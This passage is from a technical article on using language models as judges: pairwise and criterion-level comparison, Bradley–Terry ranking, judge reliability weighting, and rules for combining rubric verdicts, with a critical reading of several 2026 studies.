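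The saving is small for small sets. With six attempts, five rounds of three comparisons cover all 15 pairs, and with fewer than five attempts Wu and colleagues compare every pair. By the same formula, 100 responses would need 450 comparisons instead of 4,950, but that is still 4.5 times as many calls as scoring each response once.

Wu and colleagues also save calls by showing each pair once, in a random order, rather than twice with the order swapped. Position bias then adds noise to the ranking but doesn't systematically favour any attempt. The judge marks each preference as slight, clear or strong, and the Bradley–Terry fit gives it a weight of 1, 2 or 3. The fit also penalises large scores, because otherwise an attempt that won all five of its comparisons would have no finite score.

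Each call is more informative when the two responses are similar in quality, because a lopsided comparison reveals little about the size of the gap. But judges are also least consistent on close pairs, so a Swiss schedule uses most of its calls on the hardest judgements.

Xu and colleagues use a similar method to add a new model to a leaderboard. They choose each opponent based on the new model's results so far, much as a binary search narrows down a position in a list. On a leaderboard of 20 models, the new model is compared with five others instead of all of them. The resulting rankings agreed with Chatbot Arena almost exactly as well as rankings made by comparing all pairs.

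### Do the rankings match accuracy?

Open-ended tasks have no correct ranking to check against, so Remeli and Hardt used five benchmarks with known answers. They removed the options from the multiple-choice questions so models had to write their own answers. The judge, a small OpenAI model called gpt-oss-20b, then picked whichever of two answers it considered more likely to be correct, without seeing the answer key. The researchers fitted Bradley–Terry scores to these choices and compared the resulting ranking of the models with their ranking by accuracy.

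| Benchmark | Type of question | Models | Pairs of models in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro | difficult questions in many subjects | 12 | 6% |
| GSM8K | school mathematics | 27 | 7.4% |
| BBH | varied reasoning tasks | 13 | 7.7% |
| GPQA Diamond | graduate-level problems | 10 | 8.9% |
| SimpleQA | short factual questions | 11 | 20% |

Agreement was good on four of the five benchmarks. On GSM8K and BBH, Remeli and Hardt collected only about 20% to 30% of the possible comparisons, which suggests that a random sample of pairs can be enough. They claim a Spearman correlation above 0.9 throughout, but that can't be true of SimpleQA, where a fifth of the pairs among 11 models are in the wrong order and the correlation can therefore be at most about 0.87. They also left out some models so that no two were within one percentage point of each other in accuracy, although they report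 that this made little difference.

SimpleQA is also where comparison helped most. The judge itself answered only 4.9% of these questions correctly. When it marked each answer separately as correct, incorrect or not attempted, its ranking put 38.2% of pairs in the wrong order, nearly twice as many as when it compared answers. With o3 as the judge, which answers 59.3% of the questions correctly, the two methods did about equally well. Across the five benchmarks, o3's average tau was slightly higher when it marked answers separately (0.85) than when it compared them (0.81).

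This need not contradict the earlier finding that weak judges are worse at comparing, which was about accuracy on individual pairs. A ranking combines thousands of pairs, so random errors largely cancel. The judge here was also weak in a different sense, since it lacked the facts but could probably follow the instructions well enough. However, one of the four weak judges, Gemma 3 27B, did better when it marked answers singly. The test also gave comparison more data, with about 1.8 comparisons for every answer on SimpleQA.

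In almost 58% of comparisons, both answers were right or both were wrong, so the judge had to choose on a basis other than correctness. A ranking from these pairs alone still correlated with accuracy (tau of 0.68, compared with 0.80 for all pairs), partly because less accurate models more often kept going after their final answer and repeated themselves. Remeli and Hardt tested the effect of repetition on 500 pairs with o3 as the judge. When they added repetition to the first answer, o3's chance of choosing it fell from 65% to 29%. On pairs with one right and one wrong answer, repetition had no clear effect.

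The ranking therefore agrees with accuracy partly because less accurate models also tend not to stop cleanly. Training a weak model to stop cleanly might raise its ranking without making it more accurate. The researchers didn't test models trained to win comparisons and leave open whether their result extends to open-ended tasks.

### Judges of unequal reliability

When a team uses several judges, it can average their probabilities before fitting the model, but then a careless judge counts as much as a careful one. Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, propose BT-σ, which estimates each judge's reliability along with the ranking. The probability that judge $k$ prefers $i$ to $j$ becomes

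$$P_k(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_i - s_j)/\sigma_k}}.$$

If two responses are 1 point apart, a judge with $\sigma_k = 0.5$ gives the better one an 88% chance of winning the comparison, and a judge with $\sigma_k = 2$ gives it 62%. The fit needs no human labels. It assigns a high $\sigma_k$ to a judge whose probabilities stay near 50%, or contradict one another, on pairs that the combined results place far apart. That judge then has less influence on the scores.

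Qian and colleagues tested the method on SummEval, which has 100 news articles with 16 summaries each and human scores on four criteria. Eight small open models compared every pair of summaries in both orders. For one judge and one criterion, this takes 24,000 calls, whereas scoring each summary once takes 1,600.

An ordinary Bradley–Terry model fitted to the judges' probabilities had an average Spearman correlation of 0.494 with the human scores, compared with 0.505 for BT-σ. Most of the gain came from coherence, where the correlation rose from 0.539 to 0.574. For factual consistency, it fell slightly. On Topical-Chat, a set of conversational replies, the average rose from 0.585 to 0.598.

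But on SummEval the best single judge, Gemma-2-9B, reached 0.504 with an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit, so the seven other judges added almost nothing. BT-σ is useful because a team doesn't have to know in advance which judge is best. However, BT-σ needs access to the judges' probabilities, which rules out many commercial models.

BT-σ's reliability estimate for a judge, $1/\sigma_k$, follows the judge's consistency more closely than its agreement with people. On SummEval, the estimate's correlation was 0.90 with freedom from cycles and 0.72 with agreement with people. If most of the judges consistently prefer long summaries, BT-σ can treat them as reliable and carry that preference into the ranking.

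## Does it help to compare one criterion at a time?

A developer who doesn't trust a judge's overall preferences can ask for a separate verdict on each criterion. With two summaries, for example, the developer can ask which is more accurate, which is clearer and which covers more of the article.

### The case for splitting, and the halo

The most obvious advantage of comparing one criterion at a time is that the developer can see the reasons for a verdict, not just which response won. If a response wins on accuracy but loses on clarity, the developer knows what to fix and can check the accuracy verdict against the article.

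Comparing one criterion at a time should also stop a single attribute from deciding the overall comparison. Jeong and colleagues found that when the judge chose wrongly, its explanation usually mentioned the flaw in the chosen response but gave it too little weight. With separate verdicts, a response with a factual error loses on accuracy, however pleasant its tone.

Both advantages depend on judging each criterion separately, which people often fail to do. Someone who likes an essay tends to rate its grammar, structure and originality a little too high, which psychologists call the halo effect. Model judges do something similar. When Tripathi and colleagues asked them to judge formatting alone, they still tended to pick the more assertive or wordier of two equally well-formatted responses.

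A halo also limits how much extra criteria can add. Suppose a judge gives verdicts on $K$ criteria, each with an error whose standard deviation is 1, and any two of the errors have a correlation of $r$. The error in the average verdict then has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+(K-1)\,r}{K}}.$$

If the errors on five criteria are unrelated, the standard deviation of the error in their average is 0.45 times that of a single criterion. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the ratio is 0.77, and using 20 criteria only lowers it to 0.72. Most of the remaining error comes from the impression shared across the criteria, which adding more criteria doesn't reduce.

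A high correlation between a judge's verdicts on different criteria doesn't prove a halo effect, because good responses tend to be good in several ways at once. A better test is to change one attribute of a response, such as its tone, and see whether the verdicts on the other criteria change.

### From two responses to a list of verdicts

In *Open Rubric System*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe a full procedure, developed at Alibaba, for judging criterion by criterion. The judge is an ordinary language model with no special training. It follows a written guideline for choosing criteria, which covers accuracy, completeness, getting to the point, tone and several other qualities. The judge uses this guideline to write a new rubric for each pair of responses, rather than applying the guideline directly as a rubric.

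In the simplified prompt the researchers published, the judge first works out what the user wants and which faults no response may have, such as a safety risk, a broken instruction or a crucial factual mistake. It lists one to five decisive differences between the two responses, then considers what an ideal answer would contain. From these differences and the guideline, it writes a set of criteria and marks how important each is. Finally, it compares the responses on each criterion and gives a verdict from −2 to 2, where a positive number favours the first response and 0 means they are equal.

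Suppose a parent asks for five packed lunches for a child whose school has no fridge. Response A gives five quick recipes with preparation times. Response B gives five slower recipes after a long introduction, but explains why each will keep until lunchtime.

| Difference | Criterion | Importance | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only B deals with keeping food safe | The food is safe to eat at lunchtime | Core | −2 |
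| A's recipes are quicker | A busy parent can make the lunches | Important | 1 |
| B has a long introduction | The useful part comes first | Highlight | 1 |

If the parent had ruled out nuts and only B had included them, the judge would treat that criterion as a veto and give A a verdict of 100. The system, not the judge, combines the verdicts, using a formula covered in the next section.

The judge runs the procedure twice, with the order of the responses swapped the second time. If the two runs favour different responses, the system records "Same". Because the judge produces the differences, criteria and verdicts from a single prompt, it presumably writes new criteria in the second run. The swap therefore tests whether the whole procedure is stable, but it can't show which criterion caused a disagreement.

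The single prompt can also easily produce a halo effect, because the judge has read both responses before it writes the first criterion and may already favour one. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this risk and expect the difference step and the outside formula to reduce it but not remove it.

### Which part of the procedure matters?

Jia and colleagues removed parts of the system one at a time, always using the large open-weight model Qwen3-235B as the judge. They report results for every version on two collections. RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench, sets one good response against several worse ones, and the system succeeds only if the good response beats all of them. The other is the Chinese part of PPE, which has about 1,200 pairs of responses with votes from Chatbot Arena users.

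| Version | RewardBench 2 | Chinese PPE |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 90.7% | 82.3% |
| No separate step to list the differences | 88.9% | 80.6% |
| Criteria written from the prompt alone | 86.2% | 75.5% |
| Pointwise scoring | 86.1% | 76.2% |
| Guideline before refinement | 85.4% | 74.6% |

Comparing responses using criteria written after seeing them scores 4.6 points higher than pointwise judging on RewardBench 2 and 6.1 points higher on PPE. The version that writes its criteria before seeing the responses does no better than the pointwise one. Its place in the study suggests that it still compares the responses. If it does, comparison adds nothing with general criteria and helps only when the criteria fit the pair.

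The experiment can't settle this, because Jia and colleagues don't say whether the prompt-only version judged in pairs or how the pointwise version got its criteria. They also didn't test the most informative alternative, in which a judge derives criteria from the differences between two responses and then scores each response alone. If that version reached 90%, the criteria would explain the improvement. If it stayed near 86%, criteria fitted to the two responses would help only when the judge also compares them.

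Telling the judge to list the differences first helps less than showing it both responses before it writes the criteria. The 1.7-point gain on PPE is about 20 pairs.

Replacing the refined guideline with the experts' original lowers scores the most, by 5.3 points on RewardBench 2 and 7.7 on PPE. Switching from pairwise to pointwise judging lowers them less. To refine the guideline, the researchers had a smaller model propose edits to the experts' version. In each round, they kept the four of 32 edited versions that led the judge to agree most often with human choices on about 2,000 other pairs. This search may have put the pointwise version at a disadvantage, since it selected guidelines for picking the right response in a pair, and the best guideline for scoring single responses could be different.

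On PPE, the full system also used a guideline adapted to that kind of question with a small set of human preferences. Without it, accuracy was 80.9%. If the pointwise version didn't use such a guideline, the comparison overstates its disadvantage.

The treatment of ties adds more uncertainty. On PPE, 20.1% of the results were "Same", yet accuracy was 82.3%, so ties can't all have counted as errors. The judge was right on about 90% of the pairs it decided if each tie earned half a point, or 82% if the researchers excluded ties. They report the share of "Same" results only for the full system, so part of the gap between the versions could come from differences in how often they tied.

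Comparison helped less on two other collections. On RM-Bench, which tests whether style distracts a judge from content, the full system scored 93.0% and the pointwise version 91.1%. On JudgeBench, a set of hard problems in subjects such as mathematics and coding, the scores were 91.6% and 90.9%. Without the difference step, the pairwise system scored only 88.5% on JudgeBench, below the pointwise version. Comparison seems to help least where a judge can check each answer on its own, as it did when crowd workers counted spelling mistakes.

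A list of criteria doesn't give a judge abilities it lacks. For example, a judge that miscounts words will still miscount them when a criterion sets a word limit. With the small model Qwen3-8B as the judge, the system scored 26.9% on the part of RewardBench 2 that tests precise instructions, compared with 73.5% with the large judge. A scoring model another team trained from the same small model reached 49.1%.

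The study compares several ways of using criteria, but it doesn't test the same judge choosing the better response without criteria. It therefore doesn't show that using criteria helps.

### The missing comparison, on code

*CriterAlign* (Li, Cvejić and colleagues, 2026) includes that version. It tests judges on BigCodeReward, a collection of human preferences between two programs written for the same request, such as a request for a web page, a game or a diagram. The judge sees the code and, where available, its output or a screenshot, and answers A, B or tie. People preferred A in 45.0% of the 3,785 test pairs, so a judge that always answered A would score 45.0%.

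The judge in the main experiments was Qwen2.5-VL-32B, an older open-weight model that can read images. Some versions use criteria from a method called Recursive Rubric Decomposition (RRD), which splits broad criteria into finer ones and drops redundant or irrelevant ones. The ranges in the table cover two prompt wordings.

| How the judge applied the criteria | How the system chose a winner | Accuracy |
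|---|---|---|
| No criteria | One overall comparison | 60.4% |
| Simple criteria, yes or no for each response | Equal weights | 47.5% |
| Simple criteria, yes or no for each response | Weights chosen by a model | 49.6% |
| Simple criteria, yes or no for each response | Final comparison by a model | 50.3% |
| RRD criteria, yes or no for each response | Equal weights | 51.6–51.7% |
| RRD criteria, yes or no for each response | Weights chosen by a model | 54.4–55.0% |
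| RRD criteria, yes or no for each response | Final comparison by a model | 51.2–53.3% |
| RRD criteria, pairwise verdicts | Final comparison by a model | 61.8% |
| Full CriterAlign | Final comparison by a model | 66.3% |

Splitting a judgement by criterion can make it much worse. All the pointwise versions did worse than one overall comparison, and the weakest barely beat a judge that always answers A.

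In the study by Li and colleagues, switching from pointwise to pairwise criteria gains between 8.5 and 10.6 points when a model makes the final comparison in both cases. The paper reports a gain of 6.8 points, from 55.0% to 61.8%, but this figure combines two changes, because the 55.0% comes from a weighted sum and the 61.8% from a final comparison by a model. Part of the gain from pairwise verdicts must come from replacing yes-or-no scores, which are the coarsest possible. Pointwise criteria scored from 1 to 7 would have been a fairer baseline, but the study did not test them.

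In CriterAlign, a final judge weighs the criteria. It reads the request, both programs, any output and the list of verdicts, then answers A, B or tie. Li and colleagues prefer this to a fixed sum because the importance of a criterion depends on the case. One serious bug may outweigh several small advantages in style, while in web design the look of the page may be decisive.

When the final judge in the pointwise versions also saw both programs, adding the yes-or-no labels lowered its score from 60.4% to at most 53.3%.

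### How much of the gain comes from splitting?

CriterAlign adds three things to pairwise verdicts. First, when a criterion ends in a tie, a model replaces it with up to two narrower ones, in case the original was too broad to show a difference. Second, the judge repeats each verdict with the programs swapped, and the system discards verdicts that change. Third, it adds written guidance about what people care about in code. To produce this guidance, the researchers ran the overall judge on a separate fifth of the data, and a model summarised how the judge's choices and reasons differed from human ones.

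The guidance is unrelated to splitting the comparison by criterion, so Li and colleagues also gave it to the judge that makes one overall comparison. They repeated the test on WebDevJudge, a collection of preferences about web development, without writing new guidance.

| Collection | Method | Without guidance | With guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigCodeReward | One overall comparison | 60.4% | 64.4% |
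| BigCodeReward | Criterion by criterion | 62.2% | 66.3% |
| WebDevJudge | One overall comparison | 65.0% | 67.7% |
| WebDevJudge | Criterion by criterion | 68.0% | 68.7% |

Splitting the judgement adds 1 to 3 points in these tests. On BigCodeReward, guidance about what people want adds about 4 points with either method, twice as much as splitting does, so it accounts for most of the improvement from 60.4% to 66.3%. The guideline is also important in the Open Rubric System.

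Splitting the judgement by criterion also costs far more. CriterAlign produces about 20 verdicts for each pair, then repeats them with the pair in reverse order. Just replacing the tied criteria takes nearly three extra calls per pair, even with batching. A team with a small budget should probably improve the instructions for an overall comparison first, and split the judgement only if it also needs the reasons.

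### How good are the visible reasons?

Judging one criterion at a time doesn't prevent position bias. In CriterAlign, the program shown first won 44.4% of the verdicts before filtering, and the program shown second won 31.5%. After filtering, the shares were 40.3% and 42.0%. The filter removed at least one criterion from 92.9% of pairs. Li and colleagues say that the filter removed 25,464 verdicts, or 34%, but their totals before and after differ by 19,666, or 26%.

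We can use the same figures to check roughly whether the verdicts for a pair are independent. If they were, with 20 verdicts per pair and these shares, the first program would win more criteria than the second in about 70% of pairs, and the second would win more in about 21%. The actual figures before filtering were 56.4% and 39.1%, so verdicts on the same pair must tend to go the same way. That could be a halo effect, or one program may really be better in most respects. Swapping the order doesn't help distinguish these explanations, because both would favour the same program in either order.

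One case that Li and colleagues describe in detail suggests a halo effect. The request was for a C++ program that displays Rule 30, a pattern in which each cell in a row turns on or off according to its own state and those of its two neighbours. The overall judge chose Program A because it was simpler. CriterAlign chose Program B. The paper lists five of the verdicts behind that choice, and all five favour B with high confidence.

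B is clearly the right choice, but the list omits the reason. Program A gives the wrong result for three of the eight possible combinations of neighbouring cells, so it prints a single mark moving diagonally across the screen instead of Rule 30's spreading triangle. The listed verdicts favour B for its good use of colour, attractive display, consistent output at larger sizes, settings that can be changed while the program runs, and consistent treatment of edge cells. An unlisted verdict may have caught the error, but the paper's discussion doesn't mention the error either.

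One of the five verdicts is wrong. B won the criterion for letting the user change the settings while the program runs, but neither program allows this, as Li and colleagues themselves point out. A judge that already favoured B and then looked for reasons would produce this kind of list.

A judge that writes criteria after seeing both responses can also turn a feature of its favourite into a standard for both. The criterion about colour shows this, because only B uses colour and the user never asked for it. Two of the five criteria concern the output's appearance, so a rule that counted verdicts would count much the same advantage twice.

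Visible reasons are still useful because a person can check them, as in this example. But a list of criteria shows only what the judge wrote, which may not be what drove its choice. To find out, a developer could remove the colours from Program B and see whether the other verdicts change.

### Do pointwise labels already contain the verdicts?

Xie and colleagues argue for keeping criteria pointwise because pointwise labels are richer. If a judge has marked two responses against the same rubric, a program can work out which has the higher total, but nobody can infer from a preference which criteria each response met.

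That holds for a single overall preference, but criterion-level verdicts do show where each response won.

Suppose first that a criterion is a plain matter of fact, such as whether a response gives a phone number. Let $z(A)$ be 1 if Response A meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't, and define $z(B)$ likewise. These two labels determine which response, if either, does better on the criterion.

| $z(A)$ | $z(B)$ | Verdict |
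|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | A wins |
| 0 | 1 | B wins |
| 1 | 1 | Tie |
| 0 | 0 | Tie |

The argument works here because the pointwise labels determine the pairwise verdict, but you can't tell from a tie whether both responses have a phone number or neither does. For criteria like this, pointwise labels contain more information, and the judge can reuse them when comparing a third response.

Clarity is different because it comes in degrees. Let $u(A)$ and $u(B)$ be how clear the two responses are, and suppose the judge labels a response "yes" if its clarity is above some threshold $t$. The labels differ only if $t$ lies between $u(A)$ and $u(B)$. If both responses pass but A is much clearer, the labels tie and a comparison favours A. Neither kind of judgement then determines the other, because the comparison doesn't show that both responses pass and the labels don't show which is clearer.

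A lenient threshold makes the loss worse. If 80% of responses pass, and the two in a pair pass or fail independently, their labels differ on only 32% of pairs ($2 \times 0.8 \times 0.2$). A judge that gives a probability instead of a yes or no doesn't necessarily solve this, because the probability measures the judge's confidence that a response passes, which may be 99% for both responses.

Data from Xie and colleagues show how often labels fail to separate two responses. Their collection, PointRubric, has 1,042 prompts, each with a six-criterion rubric and several responses. One response to each prompt meets all six criteria by design. Another comes from a smaller model that wasn't given the rubric, yet it is also labelled as meeting all six criteria on 486 prompts (47%), so the two responses tie. The study doesn't compare them directly, so some of the ties may be correct, but it would be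 surprising if 486 pairs from two different models were all equally clear and complete.

The labels are also least reliable for qualities that come in degrees. A person checked 600 of GPT-4o's labels and agreed with 90.9% of them, weighted by importance. The disagreements were mainly about completeness, specificity and clarity, rather than facts or firm requirements. People and models may find the same quality in a response but disagree about how much of it is needed for a "yes".

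Xie and colleagues also tested Rubric-RM, a model that compares two responses under a rubric, on pairs from PointRubric. They counted the response with the higher total from GPT-4o's pointwise labels as the right one. Among its readable answers, Rubric-RM picked the right response on at most 57.5% of pairs, while a pointwise judge built on a smaller model reached 92.4%. But the researchers had trained the pointwise judge on GPT-4o's labels, so this test shows that the judge learned to imitate those labels. They also left out pairs with tied totals, where a comparison would have the most to add.

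Information also has to be accurate to be useful. Yes-or-no labels for two programs contain all the information that Xie and colleagues say they do, but on BigCodeReward the labels predicted human preferences worse than any of the pairwise methods.

A rubric can use both pointwise and pairwise judgements. The Open Rubric System uses programs to check each response separately against word limits, formats and other firm requirements, and it compares responses on qualities such as helpfulness and creativity.

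## How can criterion-level verdicts be combined outside the judge?

In external aggregation, the judge only compares two responses on each criterion, and a fixed rule combines the verdicts into an overall result. CriterAlign, from the previous section, collects verdicts in a similar way but lets a model make the final decision, so the outcome of three wins and a loss cannot be predicted in advance. With an external rule, anyone can recompute the result or try a different rule without calling the judge again.

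Separate verdicts also give more information about each criterion. If a judge weighs ten criteria equally in one overall comparison, an advantage in clarity affects the choice only a tenth as much as it would affect a verdict on clarity alone. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) calls this criterion dilution and shows that, with $K$ equally weighted criteria, the information an overall choice gives about any one of them is reduced by a factor of order $1/K^2$. With ten criteria, it takes roughly a hundred overall choices to learn as much about clarity as from one verdict on clarity alone. This benefit is lost if a rule simply adds up the ten verdicts, because clarity again contributes only a tenth of the total.

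### Seven rules applied to one pair

Suppose Response A is slightly more accurate than Response B, but much less complete and slightly less clear. On a scale from −2 to 2, where positive numbers favour A, the verdicts are +1, −2 and −1. The weights are 0.5 for accuracy, 0.3 for completeness and 0.2 for clarity. In the table, $v_k$ is the verdict on criterion $k$, $w_k$ is its weight, and $\operatorname{sgn}(v_k)$ is +1 for a win by A, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss.

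| Rule | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted mean | $\sum_k w_k v_k \,/ \sum_k w_k$ | 0.5 − 0.6 − 0.2 = −0.3, so B wins |
| Weighted vote | $\sum_k w_k \operatorname{sgn}(v_k)$ | 0.5 − 0.3 − 0.2 = 0, a tie |
| Simple majority | $\sum_k \operatorname{sgn}(v_k)$ | 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, so B wins |
| Priority order | $\operatorname{sgn}(v_k)$ for the most important criterion with $v_k \neq 0$ | Accuracy comes first, so A wins |
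| Hard requirement | A response that meets the requirement beats one that doesn't; otherwise another rule decides | Depends on a separate check |
| Dominance | A wins if every $v_k \geq 0$ and at least one is above 0; B wins in the reverse case | No answer |
| Fitted rule | $P(A \text{ wins}) = 1/(1 + e^{-\sum_k \beta_k v_k})$, with each $\beta_k$ estimated from human choices | Depends on the estimates |

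Different rules can turn the same verdicts into a win for A, a win for B, a tie or no answer, even if the judge assessed every criterion correctly. The rules differ in how much accuracy they trade for completeness and clarity.

B wins under the weighted mean, but the result would be a tie if the judge had called A slightly less complete instead of much less complete. With the original grades, A would win if accuracy had more than about 62% of the weight and the rest were still split three to two. A team that doesn't trust the judge to tell slight differences from clear ones may prefer a weighted vote, which doesn't use the grades.

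A simple majority needs no weights, but its result depends on how the author divides the criteria. If the author splits clarity into wording and layout, and B wins on both, B's lead grows from 2–1 to 3–1 although neither response has changed. A weighted vote avoids this if the author splits clarity's weight between the two new criteria.

The fitted rule replaces the author's weights with estimates of how much people care about each criterion. If the estimates were 1.5 for accuracy, 0.5 for completeness and 0.2 for clarity, the sum would be 0.3 and A would have a 57% chance of winning. A later section explains how to learn such weights and when they are reliable.

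### Taking the criteria in order

A priority order suits cases in which no amount of clarity should make up for a factual error. Its weakness is that even a tiny difference on the first criterion decides the result. Model judges make this worse because they rarely declare ties in pairwise comparisons. If formatting came first, it would decide more than 90% of the pairs that Tripathi and colleagues made equal in formatting, and the other criteria would not count for those pairs.

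Priority orders also work with more than two options. *Ranking alternatives from opinions on criteria* (Suzuki, Moretti and Aleandri, 2025) describes two methods by Hannu Nurmi for choosing a voting rule from the properties it satisfies. In the paper's example, there are seven voting rules, and three voters each rank six properties. Each voter's top-ranked property gets 6 points, the second 5, and so on.

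The first method goes through the properties from the highest total to the lowest, keeping only the voting rules that have every property considered so far. It stops when the next property would eliminate all the remaining rules. Monotonicity comes first and removes one voting rule, the next property removes two more, and the third leaves only the Copeland and Kemeny rules. The second method adds up the points for all the properties a voting rule has. Copeland and Kemeny again score highest, with 54 points each, and the next best rule has 43.

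The two methods agree here because Copeland and Kemeny have five of the six properties and lack only consistency, which ranks fifth. The methods would disagree if there were a single voter who ranked consistency first and the other five properties in the order Suzuki and colleagues list them. Copeland and Kemeny would still have the most points, 15 each against 13 for the closest rival, but the priority order would eliminate them in the first step.

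### Requirements that nothing can offset

A hard requirement, or veto, needs a separate check of each response, because a comparison can show that A is safer than B but not that A is safe. The designer also needs a policy for pairs in which both responses fail the check.

*V-Rubrics* (2026), a method for training models that answer questions about images, combines a veto with a weighted sum. A response earns credit for a correct final answer and for each criterion it meets, in proportion to the criterion's weight. The rubric also lists pitfalls, or forbidden mistakes, and a single confirmed pitfall cancels both kinds of credit.

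The Open Rubric System can impose a veto through the verdict of 100 described in the previous section. In a weighted mean, 100 outweighs verdicts of −2 on all the other criteria if the veto criterion has more than about 2% of the total weight. This works for choosing a winner, but a few such results would dominate an average over many pairs.

Jia and colleagues also use programs to check requirements such as word limits. A failed check can either rule a response out or add a penalty. With the penalty, a response's reward for training is its weighted mean against an anchor, plus $\gamma$ for each check it passes and minus $\gamma$ for each check it fails. Failing a check instead of passing it therefore lowers the reward by $2\gamma$. Since the weighted mean normally runs from −2 to 2, the penalty works as a veto only if $\gamma$ is at least 2. If $\gamma = 0.5$, a response that breaks the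 word limit can still beat one that keeps to it if its weighted mean is more than one grade higher.

### When the weights are uncertain

Dominance requires no weights, but it gives no answer when the criteria conflict. A team that knows something about the weights can settle more pairs. Suppose it agrees only that accuracy matters at least as much as completeness, and completeness at least as much as clarity. It then needs to check three extreme weightings: all the weight on accuracy, half each on accuracy and completeness, and a third on each criterion. If A wins or ties under all three, it does so under every weighting the team allows.

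In the worked pair, the three cases give +1, −0.5 and −0.67, so the team still can't name a winner. If A were instead slightly more accurate, slightly less complete and equally clear, the cases would give +1, 0 and 0. The team could then choose A because it would never do worse than B, even though plain dominance would give no answer.

*Cautious Learning of Multiattribute Preferences* (2022) applies similar caution to rules fitted to a person's choices. A standard optimisation program can check whether any additive rule of a given form fits all the observed choices. Several rules often fit, and they may rank a new pair differently. The method therefore predicts a preference only when a dominance relation derived from the observed choices supports it. An evaluator can send the remaining pairs to a person.

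Exact weights may matter less than the effort people put into them suggests. *From Relevance to Utility* (2026) tests a rubric for Yuanbao, a search service, on 2,000 pairs of search result sets. A model scored both sets in each pair, and its preference agreed with a person's on 79.3% of pairs when the criteria had individual weights and 79.0% when the weights were equal, a difference of about six pairs. Removing the negative criteria, which penalise faults, lowered agreement to 72.8%, and removing the whole rubric lowered it to 68.7%.

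One likely reason is that weights can change the winner only when the criteria favour different responses, while the content of the criteria affects every pair. If one response is better on every criterion, any positive weights give the same result.

### Does this avoid the weighted sum?

Jia and colleagues present external aggregation in the Open Rubric System as a way of "avoiding pointwise weighted scalarization", the usual weighted sum of scores. Their formula is the weighted mean from the table:

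$$s = \frac{\sum_k w_k v_k}{\sum_k w_k}.$$

The packed lunches in the previous section had verdicts of −2, 1 and 1. With illustrative weights of 3, 2 and 1, $s = (-6 + 2 + 1)/6 = -0.5$, so B wins.

The claim is correct in that the judge never has to give either response an absolute score. Jia and colleagues attribute this to aggregation outside the judge, but it is possible because the judge compares the responses. An ordinary weighted sum is also calculated outside the judge, yet it needs absolute scores. Their formula is still a weighted sum, but it adds up comparisons instead of scores.

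In one case, the two kinds of sum are exactly equivalent. Suppose every response has a fixed pointwise score $s_k(y)$ on each criterion, every verdict is the difference between two such scores, and the weights are fixed and add up to 1. Then

$$\sum_k w_k v_k = \sum_k w_k\,[s_k(A) - s_k(B)] = \sum_k w_k s_k(A) - \sum_k w_k s_k(B) = S(A) - S(B).$$

The combined verdict is the difference between the two weighted scores, so both methods choose the same winner by the same margin. If the weights don't add up to 1, dividing by their total changes the margin but not the winner.

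In the example from the first section, A scored 6 for accuracy and 4 for clarity, and B scored 5 and 7. The verdicts would be +1 and −3, and with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 they combine to 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2. This equals the difference between the weighted scores, 5.4 − 5.6.

If combining comparisons outside the judge gives a different result, at least one of the assumptions must be false. Comparison itself may improve the judge's verdicts. For instance, a judge that sees both responses may notice that one leaves out a side effect, an omission it would have overlooked if it had read that response alone.

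The limits of the scale can also change the result. If the scale stops at −2, the judge can't report B's three-point lead in clarity, so the combined verdict becomes 0.7 − 0.6 = +0.1 and A wins instead of B. Rounding small differences to zero can have a similar effect. *Intransitivity in Theory and in the Real World* (2015) shows that such rounding can even make consistent preferences circular, which the next section discusses.

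The criteria or weights can also change from pair to pair, as they do in the Open Rubric System. A response then has no single weighted score. For example, A's total is 5.4 with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, but 4.8 with weights of 0.4 and 0.6 for a different pair. Adapting the criteria to each pair may account for much of the system's advantage, since the version that wrote its criteria from the prompt alone did no better than pointwise scoring.

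A program can also combine the verdicts by majority vote or by a priority order of criteria, and either rule can choose a different winner than a weighted sum of the same differences. It can apply these rules to pointwise scores too, by subtracting the scores on each criterion and using the sign of each difference. A fair test of pairwise against pointwise judging would therefore use the same rule, criteria and weights for both.

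A team can also test whether a judge's verdicts are differences between fixed scores. If they are, then on every criterion the verdict for A against C must equal the verdict for A against B plus the verdict for B against C. On a scale from −2 to 2, this equality can't hold when A beats B by 2 and B beats C by 2, because the verdict for A against C would have to be 4.

### Equal weights with unequal influence

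Two criteria with the same weight can affect the result very differently if the judge's scores vary more on one than on the other. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, call this reward gain imbalance. Their judge is a language model that answers "yes" or "no" to whether one response meets one criterion. The score is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "yes" to the probability of "no", so it is positive when "yes" is more likely and grows with the judge's confidence in "yes".

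A criterion's gain, $\Delta_k$, is the average score of responses that meet it minus the average score of those that don't. If the criterion has weight $w_k$, its actual influence on the total is $w_k \Delta_k$. Suppose three criteria have equal weights and the judge gives these scores:

| Criterion | Score for A | Score for B | Which response meets it? | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 3 | −3 | A | 6 |
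| Completeness | 2 | −2 | A | 4 |
| Format | −9 | 9 | B | 18 |

The judge is right on every criterion, and A meets two of the three. But B wins, with an average score of +1.33 to A's −1.33, because the judge is much more confident about format than about the other two criteria.

Fan and colleagues split such a difference into three parts. Let $R$ be a response's average score, $n$ the number of criteria it meets, $K$ the number of criteria and $\bar\Delta$ the average gain. Let $t_k$ be 1 if only A meets criterion $k$, −1 if only B does, and 0 otherwise. Then

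$$R_A - R_B = \frac{\bar\Delta\,(n_A - n_B)}{K} + \frac{1}{K}\sum_k (\Delta_k - \bar\Delta)\,t_k + E.$$

The first part is the lead A would have if all the gains were equal. The second is the effect of unequal gains, and $E$ contains the judge's random errors. In the example, the unequal gains contribute −5.78, which outweighs A's lead of 3.11. With no random errors, the total is −2.67.

The imbalance is substantial in practice. Fan and colleagues measured the gains of Mistral-7B on PointRubric, the collection from the previous section, and found an average of 22.0 with a standard deviation of 9.3. A criterion one standard deviation above the average therefore has about two and a half times the influence of a criterion one standard deviation below it. Some of this variation is probably chance, because each gain comes from the few responses to one prompt.

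### Why equal gains make the ranking worse

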